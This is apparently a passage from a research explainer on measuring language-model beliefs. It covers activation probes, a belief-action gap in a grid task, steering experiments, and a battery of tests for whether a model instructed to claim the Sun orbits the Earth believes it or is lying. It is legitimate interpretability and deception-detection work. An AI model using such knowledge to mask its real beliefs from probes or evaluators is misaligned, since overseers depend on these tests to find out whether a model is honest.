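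Probes on the model's activations gave a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$, meaning the model's position and whether it had the key and the door was open. The researchers estimated the model's preferences by fitting a value function to its moves. If $V(s,a)$ is the value of the position that move $a$ leads to from state $s$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a)].$$

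Suppose the probes indicate that the model assigns 80% probability to being at position A and 20% to being at B. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving up is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. The expected value is then 0.8 for moving right and 0.2 for moving up. If the model moves up, the gap is the difference, 0.6. If it moves right, the gap is zero even if it is really at B, because its choice fits its belief.

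The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions, comparing the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer immediately.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap, states not used to train the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
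| Exact position decoded, states not used in training | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Value function predicts the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's choices fit its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become harder to decode, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer representation of the grid. Before reasoning, the value function predicted the model's moves little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. Some of the initial mismatch between beliefs and choices could therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the model preferred.

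Asking the model about its surroundings gives more direct evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then chose to move into it. In decisions that included reports about its surroundings, the model's preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but the correctness of at least one report changed in only 14 of those cases. Its choices could evidently change without any visible change in belief.

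Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice of move. Adding a sentence that endorsed a different move always switched the model's preference when it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and still switched it 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Steering the model's activations toward a target move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. A test of belief that relies on a single action or a single steering vector could therefore easily give the wrong result.

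### A model told to say that the Sun orbits the Earth

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to say that the Sun orbits the Earth whenever the subject comes up. The model could obey by copying the sentence, without retrieving any facts about astronomy. If the prompt instead told it to answer every question wrongly, the model would generally have to work out the right answer first. Both instructions are worth testing with the same tests.

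| Test | Favours a changed answer only | Favours a changed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the instruction during the conversation | The model says that the Earth orbits the Sun | It keeps defending the false claim |
| Ask about something that depends on the Earth's motion | Its reasoning assumes that the Earth moves | Its reasoning assumes that the Earth stays still |
| Ask for a bet or a plan that depends on the fact | The bet or plan fits the real solar system | It fails in the way the false claim would predict |
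| Apply a frozen mixed-context probe | True statements about the orbit score higher | False ones score higher, while other facts read normally |
| Change the truth signal for the orbit | Pushing it toward "false" makes indirect answers wrong | Pushing it toward "true" makes indirect answers right |

**Withdrawing the instruction** is the weakest test. As with steering, a truthful answer afterward doesn't show what the model represented during the lie. If the model keeps defending the false claim, it may only be staying consistent with its earlier replies.

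If a model says that the Sun orbits the Earth, an indirect question about parallax could help test whether it believes this. As the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars appear to shift slightly against distant ones. For a star 2 parsecs away, the standard measure of this shift is half an arcsecond, and it would be one arcsecond if the Earth's orbit were twice as wide. The model could recall the first figure from a textbook, so asking about the wider orbit is a better test of whether it reasons from the Earth's motion. If it answers correctly while still saying that the Sun orbits the Earth, its belief probably didn't change. If it says that there would be no shift, it may believe the claim or may be pretending thoroughly.

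**A bet** has the problem that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, since the model gains nothing by winning. It is more useful to ask for a plan with consequences, such as a programme of telescope observations or a course for a crewed spacecraft, where a mistake would endanger the crew. The scorer should check the plan's predictions rather than its wording, because engineers often use Earth-centred coordinates to calculate correctly. A model whose plan would endanger the crew because it relies on the false claim provides stronger evidence of belief than one that repeats the claim in conversation. Even so, the first model may have represented the right fact and failed to use it, like the model that walked into walls.

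The researcher should train the mixed-context probe on honest and lying prompts about subjects other than astronomy. They then freeze the probe and apply it to many statements about the Earth's orbit, since a single statement could score high or low for reasons unrelated to truth. If the probe ranks the false statements above the true ones, the researcher should test unrelated facts under the same prompt. If the ranking is reversed for those too, the truth direction may have rotated, and a probe retrained on those facts should again work on the orbit statements. If the ranking is reversed only for the orbit statements, a change in the model's belief about the orbit becomes more plausible, though the probe could still be detecting what the current speaker would claim.

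The causal intervention can help rule that out. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a similar test with the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry". If pushing the sentence's representation toward "false" makes a model recommend a newspaper in the rain, the model was probably using that representation as a belief. In the Earth's orbit example, if the intervention changes the parallax answer but the model keeps repeating the sentence from its prompt, the fact and the required answer are represented separately. When the model is instructed to answer wrongly, the intervention should also change the lie, because the model now treats a different answer as the wrong one. If nothing changes, the model may not use the representation, or the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong layer.
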